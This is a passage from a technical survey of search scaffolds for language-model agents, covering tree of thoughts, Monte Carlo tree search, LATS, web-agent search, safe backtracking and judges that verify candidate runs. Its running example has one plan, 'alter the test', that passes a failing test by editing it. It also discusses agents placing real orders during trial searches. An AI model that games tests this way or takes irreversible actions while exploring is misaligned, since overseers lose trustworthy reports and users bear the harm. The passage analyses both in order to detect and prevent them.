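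The scaffold can average several ratings of a state to reduce random errors, but a model that doesn't know the word "agend" will probably reject it every time. Azarmehr and colleagues prove a version of this distinction. An algorithm can average out random, independent errors with moderate extra computation, but if the errors can follow any pattern, even small ones can force the search to take exponentially many steps.

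They also prove that if the values are exact, the best algorithm extends only one state at a time, replacing it whenever the model generates a better one. Keeping many states therefore mainly protects against wrong scores. In their practical version, the scaffold keeps every state and picks the next one to extend at random, favouring better-rated states, so a low score delays a plan but doesn't delete it. With GPT-4, this solved 81% of the 100 hard games, compared with 74% for the original method, and used about a fifth fewer tokens. A game counted as solved if either of two runs succeeded.

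Rohatgi and colleagues show why going back can help even when the scorer is poor at choosing the next step. In one of their examples, the score reflects a plan's quality only up to the previous step, so it can't help choose the current step, but one step later it shows whether that choice was good. Their algorithm deletes the latest step with a probability that depends on the scores, which lets it use this delayed information.

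### Is the generator or the evaluator more important?

The same language model usually both generates and rates thoughts, so it is hard to tell which job limits the result. To test the two jobs separately, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, paired language models with artificial generators or evaluators whose accuracy they could set. They then combined models of different sizes. The table gives average success rates on the Game of 24 with Llama 3 models as generators. The smallest evaluator is a Gemma model.

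| Generator | One chain | Tree, 2B evaluator | Tree, 8B evaluator | Tree, 70B evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 70B | 10.4% | 10.8% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

Replacing the 8B generator with the 70B one raised the success rate by a factor of about 18 or more, while making the same change to the evaluator made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are better mainly at generating steps, and recommend a large generator with a small evaluator.

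Yao and colleagues had found something similar. The tree solved 74% of games when GPT-4 did both the generating and the rating. It solved 64% when GPT-4 generated and GPT-3.5 rated, and only 31% when the roles were swapped.

The game's structure helps explain this. Chen and colleagues count up to 48 possible options for the first step, 24 for the second and 8 for the third. Even with a perfect evaluator guiding the search, fewer than a quarter of the candidates at each of the first two steps could still lead to 24.

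The table doesn't support the stronger claim that the evaluator hardly matters. With the 2B evaluator, the 70B generator did barely better than a single chain, and success rose steadily with the accuracy of the artificial evaluators. The 8B and 70B models may have been about equally mediocre at rating. Some of the small generator's failures also had little to do with planning, since smaller models often copied an example from the prompt when they had to combine three equations into one.

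A tree helped less in logic puzzles with only two options per step. The 70B model solved 52.0% of them with a tree and 40.4% with a single chain, and the size of the evaluator made no difference.

### Later models

Scores on the Game of 24 rose with newer models, though they vary between studies. *MDToC* (2025) lists 88% for GPT-4o with a tree, compared with 9% for a single chain. But *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites another team's test in which GPT-4 with a tree solved only 41% of 100 randomly chosen games, far below the 74% that Yao and colleagues reported on harder ones. Details of the prompts and scaffold evidently matter a lot. More elaborate variants of the method have since come close to solving every game. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 100% on a set of 95 games for a method that also works backwards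 from the target.

Reasoning models can compare options without a tree, but in early 2025 they still had trouble with this game. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 73% on easier games and 27% on harder ones. The model most often failed by wrongly concluding that a game had no solution, much like an evaluator that rates a good state as impossible.

*A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) tested later models without a tree:

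| Model | Easier games | Harder games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% |
| o3 | 85% | 22% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62% | 32% |

These models are more than a year old and played different games from the ones GPT-4 played in 2023, so we can't tell from their scores whether a tree of thoughts would help a current reasoning model.

Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025), in *LLM-First Search*, ran a more direct test with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model. They used Sudoku and Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 with other targets and up to seven numbers. They compared breadth-first tree of thoughts with a self-guided search, in which the model decides at each step whether to continue or switch to another branch. Both methods received a list of all legal moves, so they differed only in how they rated moves and ordered the search. The paper reports that the self-guided search did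 better on the harder tasks, and that its efficiency advantage was greatest with the stronger model. The self-guided search also keeps every rejected move in a queue, so the model can return to one it underrated.

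## Monte Carlo tree search, in simulation and in the environment

Monte Carlo tree search also builds plans step by step, but it postpones low-scoring branches rather than discarding them. The scaffold repeatedly follows a path down from the top of the tree and uses the result at the end to correct the values of the steps along that path. The method became famous through programs that play Go, which can work out every legal move and the resulting position from the rules. A language-model agent usually has no such rules, so its scaffold has to get possible moves from the model and either predict where each one leads or try it.

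### One pass through the tree

Each node of the tree is a state, and each branch is an action. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, introduced RAP (reasoning via planning), which goes through four phases on each pass:

1. Selection: starting at the top, the scaffold picks one child at each level until it reaches a node that has no children yet.
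2. Expansion: the model samples several actions at that node, and each becomes a new child.
3. Simulation: the scaffold carries on from there, choosing one action at each step, until the task ends or the path reaches a depth limit.
4. Back-propagation: the result of the path updates the value and the visit count of every node along it.

The usual selection rule is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006. From a parent $p$, the scaffold moves to the child $s$ with the highest

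$$\mathrm{UCT}(s)=V(s)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}.$$

Here $V(s)$ is the average result of the paths through $s$, $N$ is the number of visits, and $w$ is the exploration weight. The square-root term gives a bonus to children with few visits.

Suppose a parent has had 10 visits: one when the scaffold expanded it, six that continued to its left child and three that continued to its right child. The left child has an average value of 0.8 and the right child 0.6. With $w=1$, the left child scores 0.8 + √(2.303/6) = 1.42 and the right child scores 0.6 + √(2.303/3) = 1.48. The scaffold chooses the right child, although the left child has the higher average value.

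If the path taken on that visit succeeds and returns 1, the right child's average rises to 0.7 and its UCT value becomes 1.47, against 1.43 for the left child, so the scaffold goes right again. If the path returns 0, the right child's average falls to 0.45 and its UCT value falls to 1.22, so the next visit goes left.

After the last pass, the scaffold needs a rule for the final choice. It can take the child with the highest average at each level, the most visited leaf, or the path with the highest reward on any single pass. Hao and colleagues found that the last rule often worked best. It amounts to best-of-n over all the paths the search tried, so a path can likewise win because its score is too high by chance.

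### PUCT: the model's probabilities as a guide

In UCT, the model's probabilities affect which children exist but not which of them the scaffold visits. A variant called PUCT also uses them to allocate visits:

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the scaffold has chosen it there, and $c$ is an exploration weight. The new term $\pi(a\mid s)$, called the prior, is the probability a model assigns to the action in advance.

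The two rules can favour different plans. Suppose all four plans in the failing-test example are children of one node, each visit returns the plan's test score, and both weights are 1. UCT first tries every plan once, because its bonus is infinite for a child with no visits. PUCT does not have to try every plan, and in this example an unvisited plan starts with a value of 0.

| Visits out of 50 | A: repair | B: rewrite | C: ask | D: alter the test |
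|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | 15 | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| PUCT | 42 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

UCT visits D most because D has the highest test score. Under PUCT, D's prior of 1% makes its bonus so small that the scaffold would first try D after about 8,200 visits. The scaffold would then find D's score of 1.0 and send nearly all later visits to D. The prior therefore delays D, which cheats on the test, just as long as it would delay an excellent plan with the same prior and score.

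*Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2025) uses GPT-3.5's probabilities as the search prior in text adventure games. Go programs usually train a separate network to supply this prior. The games provide a list of valid commands, averaging more than 14 per step in the hardest games, and the scaffold keeps some probability on each command. It assigns a log probability of −10 to any command missing from the model's 20 most likely answers, then flattens the distribution with a temperature of 5. If the model is almost certain of one command out of 14 and the rest are outside its top 20, that command gets a prior of about 36% and each of the others about 5%.

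Shi and colleagues' agent also changes its priors during the search. In the game Zork1, opening a trapdoor earns an immediate reward but leads to the player's death. When a path ends this way, the model writes a reflection, as in SYMPHONY, and the scaffold includes it in the prompt that produces later priors. They report better scores on various games than earlier methods that need repeated rounds of training.

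### Why more passes don't find a missing action

With a fixed list of moves, UCT is guaranteed to settle on the best move given enough passes. This works because the bonus of an unvisited or rarely visited child keeps growing as its parent collects visits, so the scaffold never abandons a move for good. For example, if one child has averaged 0.2 over ten visits and the only other child averages 0.8, the first child gets its eleventh visit once the parent has had about 270.

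This guarantee covers only the actions in the tree. Hao and colleagues point out that nobody can list every possible action in an open-ended problem, so RAP samples a fixed number when it expands a node, and later passes choose among those. If plan D isn't among five sampled children, which happens 95.1% of the time, later passes will never try it from that node.

The search can find a missing action only if the scaffold adds new children later. Progressive widening is an established way to do this, allowing a node more children as its visit count grows. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) is ambiguous about whether its method, LATS (language agent tree search), adds children later. The text describes sampling actions when the search reaches a leaf, but the pseudocode, read literally, samples new actions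 on every pass through a node. Sampling five new actions on each of 50 passes would raise D's chance of entering the tree from 4.9% to 91.9%.

More recent designs vary the number of children. *GLIDE* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each node between one and four. A node gets more children if the model was uncertain when it generated the step leading there, and fewer if that step has a high reward. This saves computation where the search seems to be going well, but a confident model may propose only one action, which gives a rare alternative very little chance of entering the tree. GLIDE draws its proposals at random from the same three small models as the smaller version of SYMPHONY. It solved 54% of its Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 43% for that version.

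Listing every valid action would remove the problem, and RAP does this in Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking coloured blocks. But the search still selects the action with the best estimated value, so if the estimates are wrong, more passes make it favour the wrong action more strongly.

### Three places to try a plan

To assign a value to a path, the scaffold must predict or observe the results of its actions. RAP has the language model predict each result. LATS carries out the actions in an environment that can return to an earlier state. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) carries them out on working websites and returns to an earlier page by replaying the actions that led to it. It uses best-first search rather than Monte Carlo tree search, always continuing from the highest-scoring page in its queue.

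| | RAP | LATS | Koh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the trial | The model's prediction, in text | A resettable environment | A self-hosted copy of a website |
| Way back to an earlier state | Reuse the stored description | Restore the earlier state and prompt | Reset the site and replay the actions |
| Actions executed during the search | None | Every action on the paths tried | Every action on the paths tried |
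| Main weakness | Wrong predictions | Needs an environment that can go back | Slow, and not feasible on most real websites |

### RAP: the model predicts the result

RAP uses the same language model to propose or rate actions and, with a different prompt, to describe the new state that would result from taking an action in the current state. In Blocksworld, for example, the model might predict that after the hand picks up an orange block, the hand holds it and the block beneath it is free.

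The main Blocksworld version computes an action's reward from the log probability the model assigns to it and the number of goal conditions the predicted state meets. The model's proposal distribution therefore affects the score, so an unusual but correct action starts at a disadvantage even when the scaffold has listed it. In one comparison, the search solved 88% of puzzles with both, 46% with the log probability alone and 21% with the goal check alone.

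| Blocksworld method | 2-step puzzles | 4-step puzzles | 6-step puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of 10 plans, picked with knowledge of the answer | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 10 passes | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 passes | 100% | 88% | 42% |

With RAP, a fairly weak model matched or beat GPT-4 in this test. Besides the search, the scaffold helped by listing only valid moves and checking the goal conditions exactly, and Blocksworld's simple rules make the next state easy to predict. On GSM8K, where the scaffold can't help in either way, ten passes raised accuracy to 48.6%, barely above the 46.8% from a majority vote among ten ordinary samples. Combining the answers from RAP's passes gave 51.6%.

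Longer plans remained difficult even with a stronger model. When its worked examples did not match the length of the puzzle, RAP with Llama-2 70B and ten passes solved 76% of 4-step puzzles but only 9% of 12-step ones. Prediction errors may explain part of this drop. A model that predicts each state correctly 95% of the time would get all of the first four states right 81% of the time, but all of the first twelve only 54% of the time.

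Web pages are harder to predict than blocks. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) gave models a page, an action and two possible next pages, one real and one with similar wording. The models of the time could not reliably pick the real one. But they chose the right action more often when the prompt included the actual outcome of each of ten candidate actions, so accurate predictions would help a web agent.

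### LATS: trials in a resettable environment

LATS runs candidate actions in the environment instead of predicting their results. It extends the ReAct loop into a tree. At each node the model samples several thoughts and actions, usually five, and the environment returns an observation for each. The model rates the new states after seeing these observations, so it can take into account what each action did. LATS also adds reflections on failed paths to later prompts.

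The value of a new node combines the model's rating with how often the model sampled the same action:

$$V(s)=\lambda\,\mathrm{LM}(s)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{SC}(s).$$

$\mathrm{LM}(s)$ is the rating, and $\mathrm{SC}(s)$ is higher for actions that appear several times among the samples, so common proposals get an extra advantage, as in RAP. Zhou and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 on HotpotQA.

One test of LATS used GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions and measured the share of answers that exactly matched the reference. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

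| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ReAct, one run | 0.32 |
| ReAct, best of 50 runs | 0.38 |
| RAP, adapted to use real actions | 0.54 |
| LATS | 0.63 |
| LATS without reflections | 0.58 |
| LATS with depth-first search | 0.42 |
| LATS without the model's scoring | 0.37 |

The agent received feedback from the environment on whether its answer was right. An agent that makes several attempts can therefore keep trying until it gets the right answer, so the scores are closer to coverage (the share of questions with at least one correct attempt) than to ordinary accuracy. All the methods received this feedback, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the scores themselves.

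Without the model's scoring, LATS did no better than the best of 50 separate ReAct runs. The search can then use only final results, which most nodes in the tree don't have. Sampling more doesn't explain LATS's gain, because even 250 ReAct runs reached only 0.42. With 100 questions, however, each score has a margin of error of nearly 0.1, so the small effect of reflections could be due to chance.

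LATS used about 173,000 tokens per question it solved. Zhou and colleagues recommend it for difficult tasks such as programming, where performance matters more than token use. Programming also suits the method because running a candidate program in a separate process is easy to undo. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% with LATS and 56.9% with ReAct. During the search, the reward was the share of tests written by a language model that a candidate program passed. The scaffold ran the real tests only on the final choice.

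### What a reset has to restore

Zhou and colleagues argue that language-model tasks often make it easy to return to an earlier state, since a scaffold can copy the earlier text into the prompt. But copying the text restores only the model's input, not the environment. That is enough on HotpotQA, where the agent's actions look up Wikipedia pages and change nothing. If the agent has deleted a file, though, the old prompt will still list it even though it is gone from the disk. They acknowledge that some environments can't be returned to an earlier state, and they limit LATS to tasks where the agent can go back.

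The WebShop experiment shows how much LATS depends on being able to retry safely. Each run ends with a purchase, and LATS could try up to 30 runs per request. It raised the share of fully successful purchases from 28% to 38% on 50 requests. Failed attempts do no harm in a simulated shop, but on a real site the same search could place many wrong orders before finding the right one.

The search in the UCT table above has the same problem. In 50 visits, an agent that searched in the environment would alter the test 22 times and ask the user two questions. A container can restore the test file, but the questions can't be unsent. Simulation avoids these side effects, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to choose a bad plan. If the model correctly predicts that the test will pass after D, D also gets the top score in simulation, and the agent executes it at the end.

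### Koh and colleagues: searching on working websites

Koh and colleagues tested their search on WebArena and VisualWebArena, which contain copies of sites such as online shops, forums and a code-hosting service. For each page from which the search continues, the scaffold works as follows:

1. GPT-4o rates the page 20 times from screenshots. A completed task counts as 1, a page on the way to success as 0.5 and a failure as 0, and the average is the page's value.
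2. If the value is high enough, or the search has used up its budget of 20 pages, the scaffold goes to the best page found.
3. Otherwise the model generates 20 proposals for the next action, and the scaffold keeps the five most frequent.
4. The scaffold adds the resulting states to the queue, each with its parent's value for the time being, and continues from the state with the highest value.

The third step can remove rare proposals before anything scores them. In the failing-test example, 20 draws include D 18.2% of the time, and when they do, D survives because there are only four plans and the step keeps five. On a web page with a dozen plausible clicks, an action that appears once in 20 samples would often miss the top five, whatever its value.

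To return to an earlier page, the scaffold resets the site and repeats all the actions that led there. The browser's back button would be faster, but it can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

| Agent | VisualWebArena, 910 tasks | WebArena, 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no search | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, with search | 26.4% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, no search | 7.6% | 7.6% |
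| Llama-3-70B, with search | 16.7% | 10.1% |

Each run in the table had at most five actions. With up to 30 actions but no search, GPT-4o scored 19.8% on VisualWebArena, which is below its score with search. Llama's gain from search came partly from GPT-4o, which rated the pages for both agents. When a weaker open model rated the pages instead, Llama with search scored 13.5% on VisualWebArena.

On a subset of 200 tasks, success rose from 24.5% without search to 32.0% with a budget of five pages and 37.0% with 20. When the same scorer was used to choose among complete runs, success levelled off at about 30%. Koh and colleagues also replaced the scorer with the benchmark's own check of whether the task was complete, which raised success to only 43.5%. In the remaining 56.5% of tasks, the search never reached a successful state within its budget, so a better final choice could not have helped.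 But the check gives no credit for partial progress, and a scorer that measured partial progress accurately might have led the search to more solutions.

Koh and colleagues estimate that a search budget of 20 can require up to 20 times as many model calls, and replaying actions takes additional time. They also recognise that their method would be unsafe on real websites, where trying an action during the search might place a real order. They suggest blocking such actions with a classifier or hand-written rules, or simulating them, but did not test any of these options.

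### Predicting one step on real websites

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed the simulation option in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* Their agent, WebDreamer, uses a language model to simulate candidate actions. A refinement step first removes proposals the model considers irrelevant, though it can also discard a good action. The model then describes how the page would change after each remaining action and rates these predicted changes. The scaffold executes only the best action, and the agent generates new candidates after it sees the real page.

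The comparison below uses GPT-4o on 233 VisualWebArena tasks. The last two columns cover the shopping site only.

| Agent | Success | Actions per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 17.6% | 4.5 | 88 |
| Tree search with real actions | 26.2% | 11.4 | 786 |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 4.5 | 179 |

WebDreamer improved success about two thirds as much as tree search did, in less than a quarter of the time. It also works where a scaffold can't reset the site. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which uses real websites, it raised success from 26% to 37%. Gu and colleagues could not run tree search on these tasks for comparison.

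WebDreamer worked best when it simulated one step ahead, so it compares the immediate effects of actions rather than planning a long sequence in advance. Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to make these predictions, using 3.1 million recorded page changes. The agent scored 35% on the same 100 tasks with the trained model's predictions, compared with 31% when the small model had not received that training.

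Simulation reduces the number of risky trials but doesn't make the chosen action reversible. If the model predicts that a button opens an order summary but it places the order, the agent discovers the mistake only after the purchase.

### Safe backtracking

Some tasks require a permanent change, such as posting a comment, so a scaffold can't ban all such actions. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree search that postpones these actions and doesn't backtrack past one after taking it. In its terms, an action is safe if it changes only temporary things, such as the scroll position or an open menu, and destructive if it changes data on the server or in the browser's storage.

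The scaffold checks twice for destructive actions. Before executing an action, it flags clicks on most buttons and any press of the Enter key, but not clicks on links or on buttons with labels such as "search". After execution, it inspects the browser's network traffic. A GET request normally only retrieves data, while POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change something. If the traffic confirms a change, the scaffold marks all earlier states as unusable and makes the current page the new root of the tree.

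Going back to an earlier state also takes more care than in Koh and colleagues' search:

1. The scaffold finds the nearest earlier page that has its own address and stays the same when the browser reloads it.
2. It opens that page in a parallel tab.
3. It repeats the few actions needed to reach the target state, and before each one it compares the page with a stored snapshot.
4. If something doesn't match, it gives up and leaves the main tab unchanged. If everything matches, it continues from the restored page.

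With GPT-4o and a budget of 20 steps, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 WebArena tasks, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' search with the same model. Tests on a subset of 155 tasks show that most of this difference has little to do with safe backtracking.

| Version of the agent | Success |
|---|---|
| Plain ReAct loop | 47.7% |
| With checks that reject invalid actions | 53.5% |
| With several varied candidates per step | 54.8% |
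| With ordinary tree search added | 51.6% |
| With handling of destructive actions and faster returns | 51.6% |
| With new rules for choosing the next action | 58.7% |
| With backtracking in a parallel tab | 60.0% |

The plain loop was already strong, and it completed about five fewer tasks when ordinary tree search was added. The full system completed eight more tasks than the version with several candidates but no tree. Most of this gain came with the rules that favour safe actions early and leave destructive ones for later. Backtracking in a parallel tab accounts for only two tasks, which could easily be chance. These tests measure completed tasks, and a safeguard could prevent harm without raising that number.

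The checks are also imprecise. Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance were destructive, so the scaffold often delays harmless clicks. Missing a destructive action is worse, because the network check detects the change only after it has happened. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that unusual page designs can make their rules fail, and describe the parallel tab as a backup. But a second tab usually shares the same account and server, so repeating a misclassified click there could submit the same form again. On sites whose content changes constantly, the snapshots may never match, so the agent has to continue from its current page, much like a ReAct loop.

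## How candidates are scored

Every design described so far, except ReAct and majority voting, needs a scorer. Scorers differ in the evidence they use. A test runs the candidate, a reward model or a judge reads it, and a judging agent can inspect the files the run changed.

### What each kind of scorer reads

An executable test runs the candidate and records the outcome, so the model's claims about its own work don't affect the result. Once someone has written the tests, running them usually takes little compute. But the scaffold needs a safe place to run them, and they catch only the faults their author anticipated. They also can't catch a candidate that alters the test itself, as plan D does.

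A trained reward model is a neural network that has learned from examples to predict ratings or correctness. An outcome reward model scores a finished answer, while a process reward model scores each step. Scoring takes little compute, but collecting the training examples takes a lot of work. RoboReward-8B, which rates videos of robots at work, learned from about 45,000 recorded attempts. Kwok, Li and colleagues note in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) that trained reward models often fail outside the domain of their training data.

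A language model needs only a suitable prompt to judge candidates, as in tree of thoughts. An agent's candidate is often a whole trajectory, so the judge may have to read tens of thousands of tokens to score one.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge is given two candidates and picks the better one. Comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons, while comparing each new candidate with the best so far takes 19. Judges tend to favour one position in the prompt, either first or second, so a well-designed scaffold runs each comparison in both orders.

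Pairwise comparison can be worth the extra judgments. Kwok and colleagues report that best-of-n selection raised accuracy on HMMT, a maths contest, from 52.0% to 63.5% when a judge scored each answer separately, and to 73.3% with pairwise comparison, which took three times as many judgments. On a set of software bugs, the difference between the two methods was much smaller (29.7% and 31.0%).

A judging agent can use its own tools to open files, run programs or look at a screen. Koh and colleagues used a simpler form of screen inspection, giving GPT-4o screenshots of web pages to rate. A screenshot can show an order confirmation page, but the judge must check the shop's records to establish that the order exists.

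| Scorer | What it reads | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Executable test | The result of running the candidate | Writing the tests and providing a safe place to run them |
| Outcome reward model | The finished answer or run | Collecting rated examples |
| Process reward model | Each partial solution | Collecting ratings for steps |
| Language model as judge | The task and one candidate | One long prompt per candidate |
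| Pairwise judge | The task and two candidates | Many long prompts |
| Judging agent | The record, files, programs or screens | A further agent run for each candidate |

### Generating a good candidate and recognising it

Suppose each run of an agent succeeds 30% of the time, and a judge accepts 80% of the successful runs and 30% of the failed ones. The scaffold picks at random among the accepted runs, or among all runs if the judge accepts none.

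| Runs | Coverage | Success of the chosen run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 53% |

If 30% of runs succeed, and the judge accepts 80% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones, then 24% of all runs are successful and accepted (0.3 × 0.8) and 21% are failed and accepted (0.7 × 0.3). Accepted runs are therefore successful 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.21) = 53% of the time. More runs bring coverage, the chance that at least one run succeeds, close to 100%, but the final choice succeeds at most 53% of the time unless the judge improves.

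*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks. The tasks cover web search, coding, reasoning over long documents, and tool use in settings such as customer service. Every agent gets the same 301 tools for every task and has to work out which ones are relevant.

DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted every task up to four times independently. Each model then compared its own attempts two at a time and kept the winner. The table shows results averaged across the five models.

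| Area | One run | Coverage with four runs | Model's own pairwise choice | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 29.7% | 24.2% | 25.1% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 26.3% |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 58.7% | 42.7% | 50.1% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 66.4% | 52.2% | 59.2% |
| Average | 31.6% | 46.2% | 36.1% | 40.2% |

Coverage (pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k runs) rose by 14.6 points on average, but scores rose by only 4.5 points when the models chose among their own runs. On tool-use tasks, choosing gave no gain. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60.1% on these tasks with one run and 56.0% when it chose among four, although its coverage reached 80.9%.

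Voting seems to have kept more than half of the gain, but that figure is doubtful because the average voting score on search and coding rose from 18.0% with one run to 22.1% with two. Two votes can only agree or tie, so voting with random tie-breaks should do no better on average than a single run. If the first runs scored low by chance, the gains from both voting and pairwise choice are overstated.

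Li and colleagues also tried 8 and 16 runs with two of the models, on coding and tool use. Coverage kept rising, and no selection method closed the gap. Gains from voting slowed while gains from pairwise comparison accelerated, so pairwise comparison may work better with large pools.

### LLM-as-a-Verifier: finer scores from the same judge

A judge that outputs only its most likely whole-number score discards information about how likely the other scores were. Suppose that on a five-point scale a judge gives one run a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another run 90% and 10%. Both runs score 5, so they tie. Weighting each score by its probability gives averages of 4.6 and 4.9, which ranks the second run higher.

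LLM-as-a-Verifier uses these averages. The judge rates a trajectory $K$ times on each of $C$ separate criteria. In the $k$-th rating on criterion $c$, let $q_{ck}(g)$ be the probability that the judge gives to score level $g$, and let $\phi_g$ be the numerical value of that level. The average score $m_{ck}$ for that rating and the trajectory's overall score $R$ are

$$m_{ck}=\sum_{g}\phi_g\,q_{ck}(g),\qquad R=\frac{\sum_{c,k}m_{ck}}{CK}.$$

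Candidates from coding agents are scored on whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of errors.

Kwok and colleagues tested each part on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out from a command line. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a successful run with a failed run of the same task, so guessing would be right half the time.

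| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 20 score levels | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 to 16 repeats | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

The first two changes appear to end at the same setting, so their gains overlap.

Finer scores helped a judge choose between two runs that rewrote a slow database query. Only one run properly checked that the new query gave the same output. Over 100 evaluations, a judge giving whole-number scores on a five-point scale preferred the correct run 12 times and tied 88 times, so breaking ties at random would make it right about 56 times. Averaging over the same scale made it right 69 times and wrong 31 times, and a 20-point scale made it right 77 times.

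Repeating an evaluation reduces only the errors that vary between repeats. In the 30% example above, suppose the judge reads each run five times and takes the majority verdict. The ceiling on the final choice rises from 53% to 71% if the judge's errors are independent, but stays at 53% if it makes the same mistake each time. Kwok and colleagues saw diminishing returns from repeats, which they attribute to correlated errors on harder examples.

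Their main results come from best-of-n selection among complete runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge in the first two rows.

| Benchmark and candidates | One run | Coverage | Chosen run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, five runs of GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 92.1% | 86.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), one run from each of three models | 76.1% | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| MedAgentBench (simulated health records), five runs of Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2% | Not listed | 73.3% |

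Selection achieved 38% of the available gain on Terminal-Bench, or about three of 89 tasks, and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. The best of the three models scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and selection added only 1.4 points over using that model alone.

The gain was much larger with weaker candidates. On a pool of 20 runs per Terminal-Bench task, success rose from 52.6% for a single run to 67.4% when the judge compared every pair. To save computation, the scaffold can first compare each run with two others, then compare all runs with the few that did best. With three leading runs, this tournament reached 66.2% with about a third of the comparisons. Each comparison still takes 24 model calls, because the judge evaluates three criteria eight times each.

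The judge can also rate individual actions before the agent runs them. On Terminal-Bench, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, success rose from 49.8% to 54.3% when the scaffold chose among nine candidate actions at each step instead of generating just one.

The method needs the probabilities of the score tokens, which some providers do not release. As a workaround, a closed model can write the analysis and a second model can turn it into a score. With GPT-5.5 as the closed model, this approach was right in 80.1% of comparisons, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

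### Agent-as-a-Verifier: checks in place of scores

A judge that reads a trajectory has access only to what the agent recorded. If the agent never printed the final file, the judge has to infer its contents. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to check the delivered files and programs themselves.

An initial analysis of LLM-as-a-Verifier's scores used five runs of each of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Selection matters only on the 36 tasks where some runs passed and others failed. Of the 180 runs on those tasks, 139 had scores between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between the two highest scores for a task was 0.049.

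Much of this bunching follows from the formula. LLM-as-a-Verifier rescales the scores $R_i$ and $R_j$ of two runs to lie between 0 and 1, then computes a preference for the first run:

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}.$$

Even if one run gets the highest possible score and the other the lowest, the preference is only 0.73. A difference of four points on the 20-point scale gives about 0.55. A run's tournament score is an average of such preferences, so it will usually be near 0.5. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so small gaps are a problem only if the noise is about as large. The judge picked a passing run on only 24 of the 36 tasks, which is stronger evidence against the scores than the small gaps are.

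Agent-as-a-Verifier works as follows:

1. The scaffold replays the run's commands in a container to recover the final files.
2. A language model lists the run's claims and links them to the recorded tool calls.
3. In a separate session, the model writes acceptance conditions from the task and basic information about the starting files. It doesn't see the run, so the run's own account cannot lower the standard.
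4. Another session looks for conditions that are missing or too strict.
5. For each condition, separate sessions propose a check, carry it out and review the evidence.
6. Ordinary code combines the results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" down to "refuted", and ranks the runs. A check that crashes never counts in a run's favour.

In the failing-test example, an acceptance condition would probably require the function to work correctly. Running the original test on plan D's code would then expose the fault.

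| Selector | 36 mixed tasks | All 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier with gpt-5.6-luna, scores written as text | 24 | 74 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier with DeepSeek V4 Flash, token probabilities | About 28 | About 78 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier with gpt-5.6-luna | 30 | 80 |
| Coverage | 36 | 86 |

Agent-as-a-Verifier's six-task lead in the first column is over a version of LLM-as-a-Verifier that lacks token probabilities, the central part of the method. Its lead over the stronger version is about two tasks. The scoring rule may also favour Agent-as-a-Verifier, because it counts a task as solved if any run tied for first place passed, and five verdicts produce ties more easily than continuous scores do. A working scaffold would have to pick one of the tied runs.

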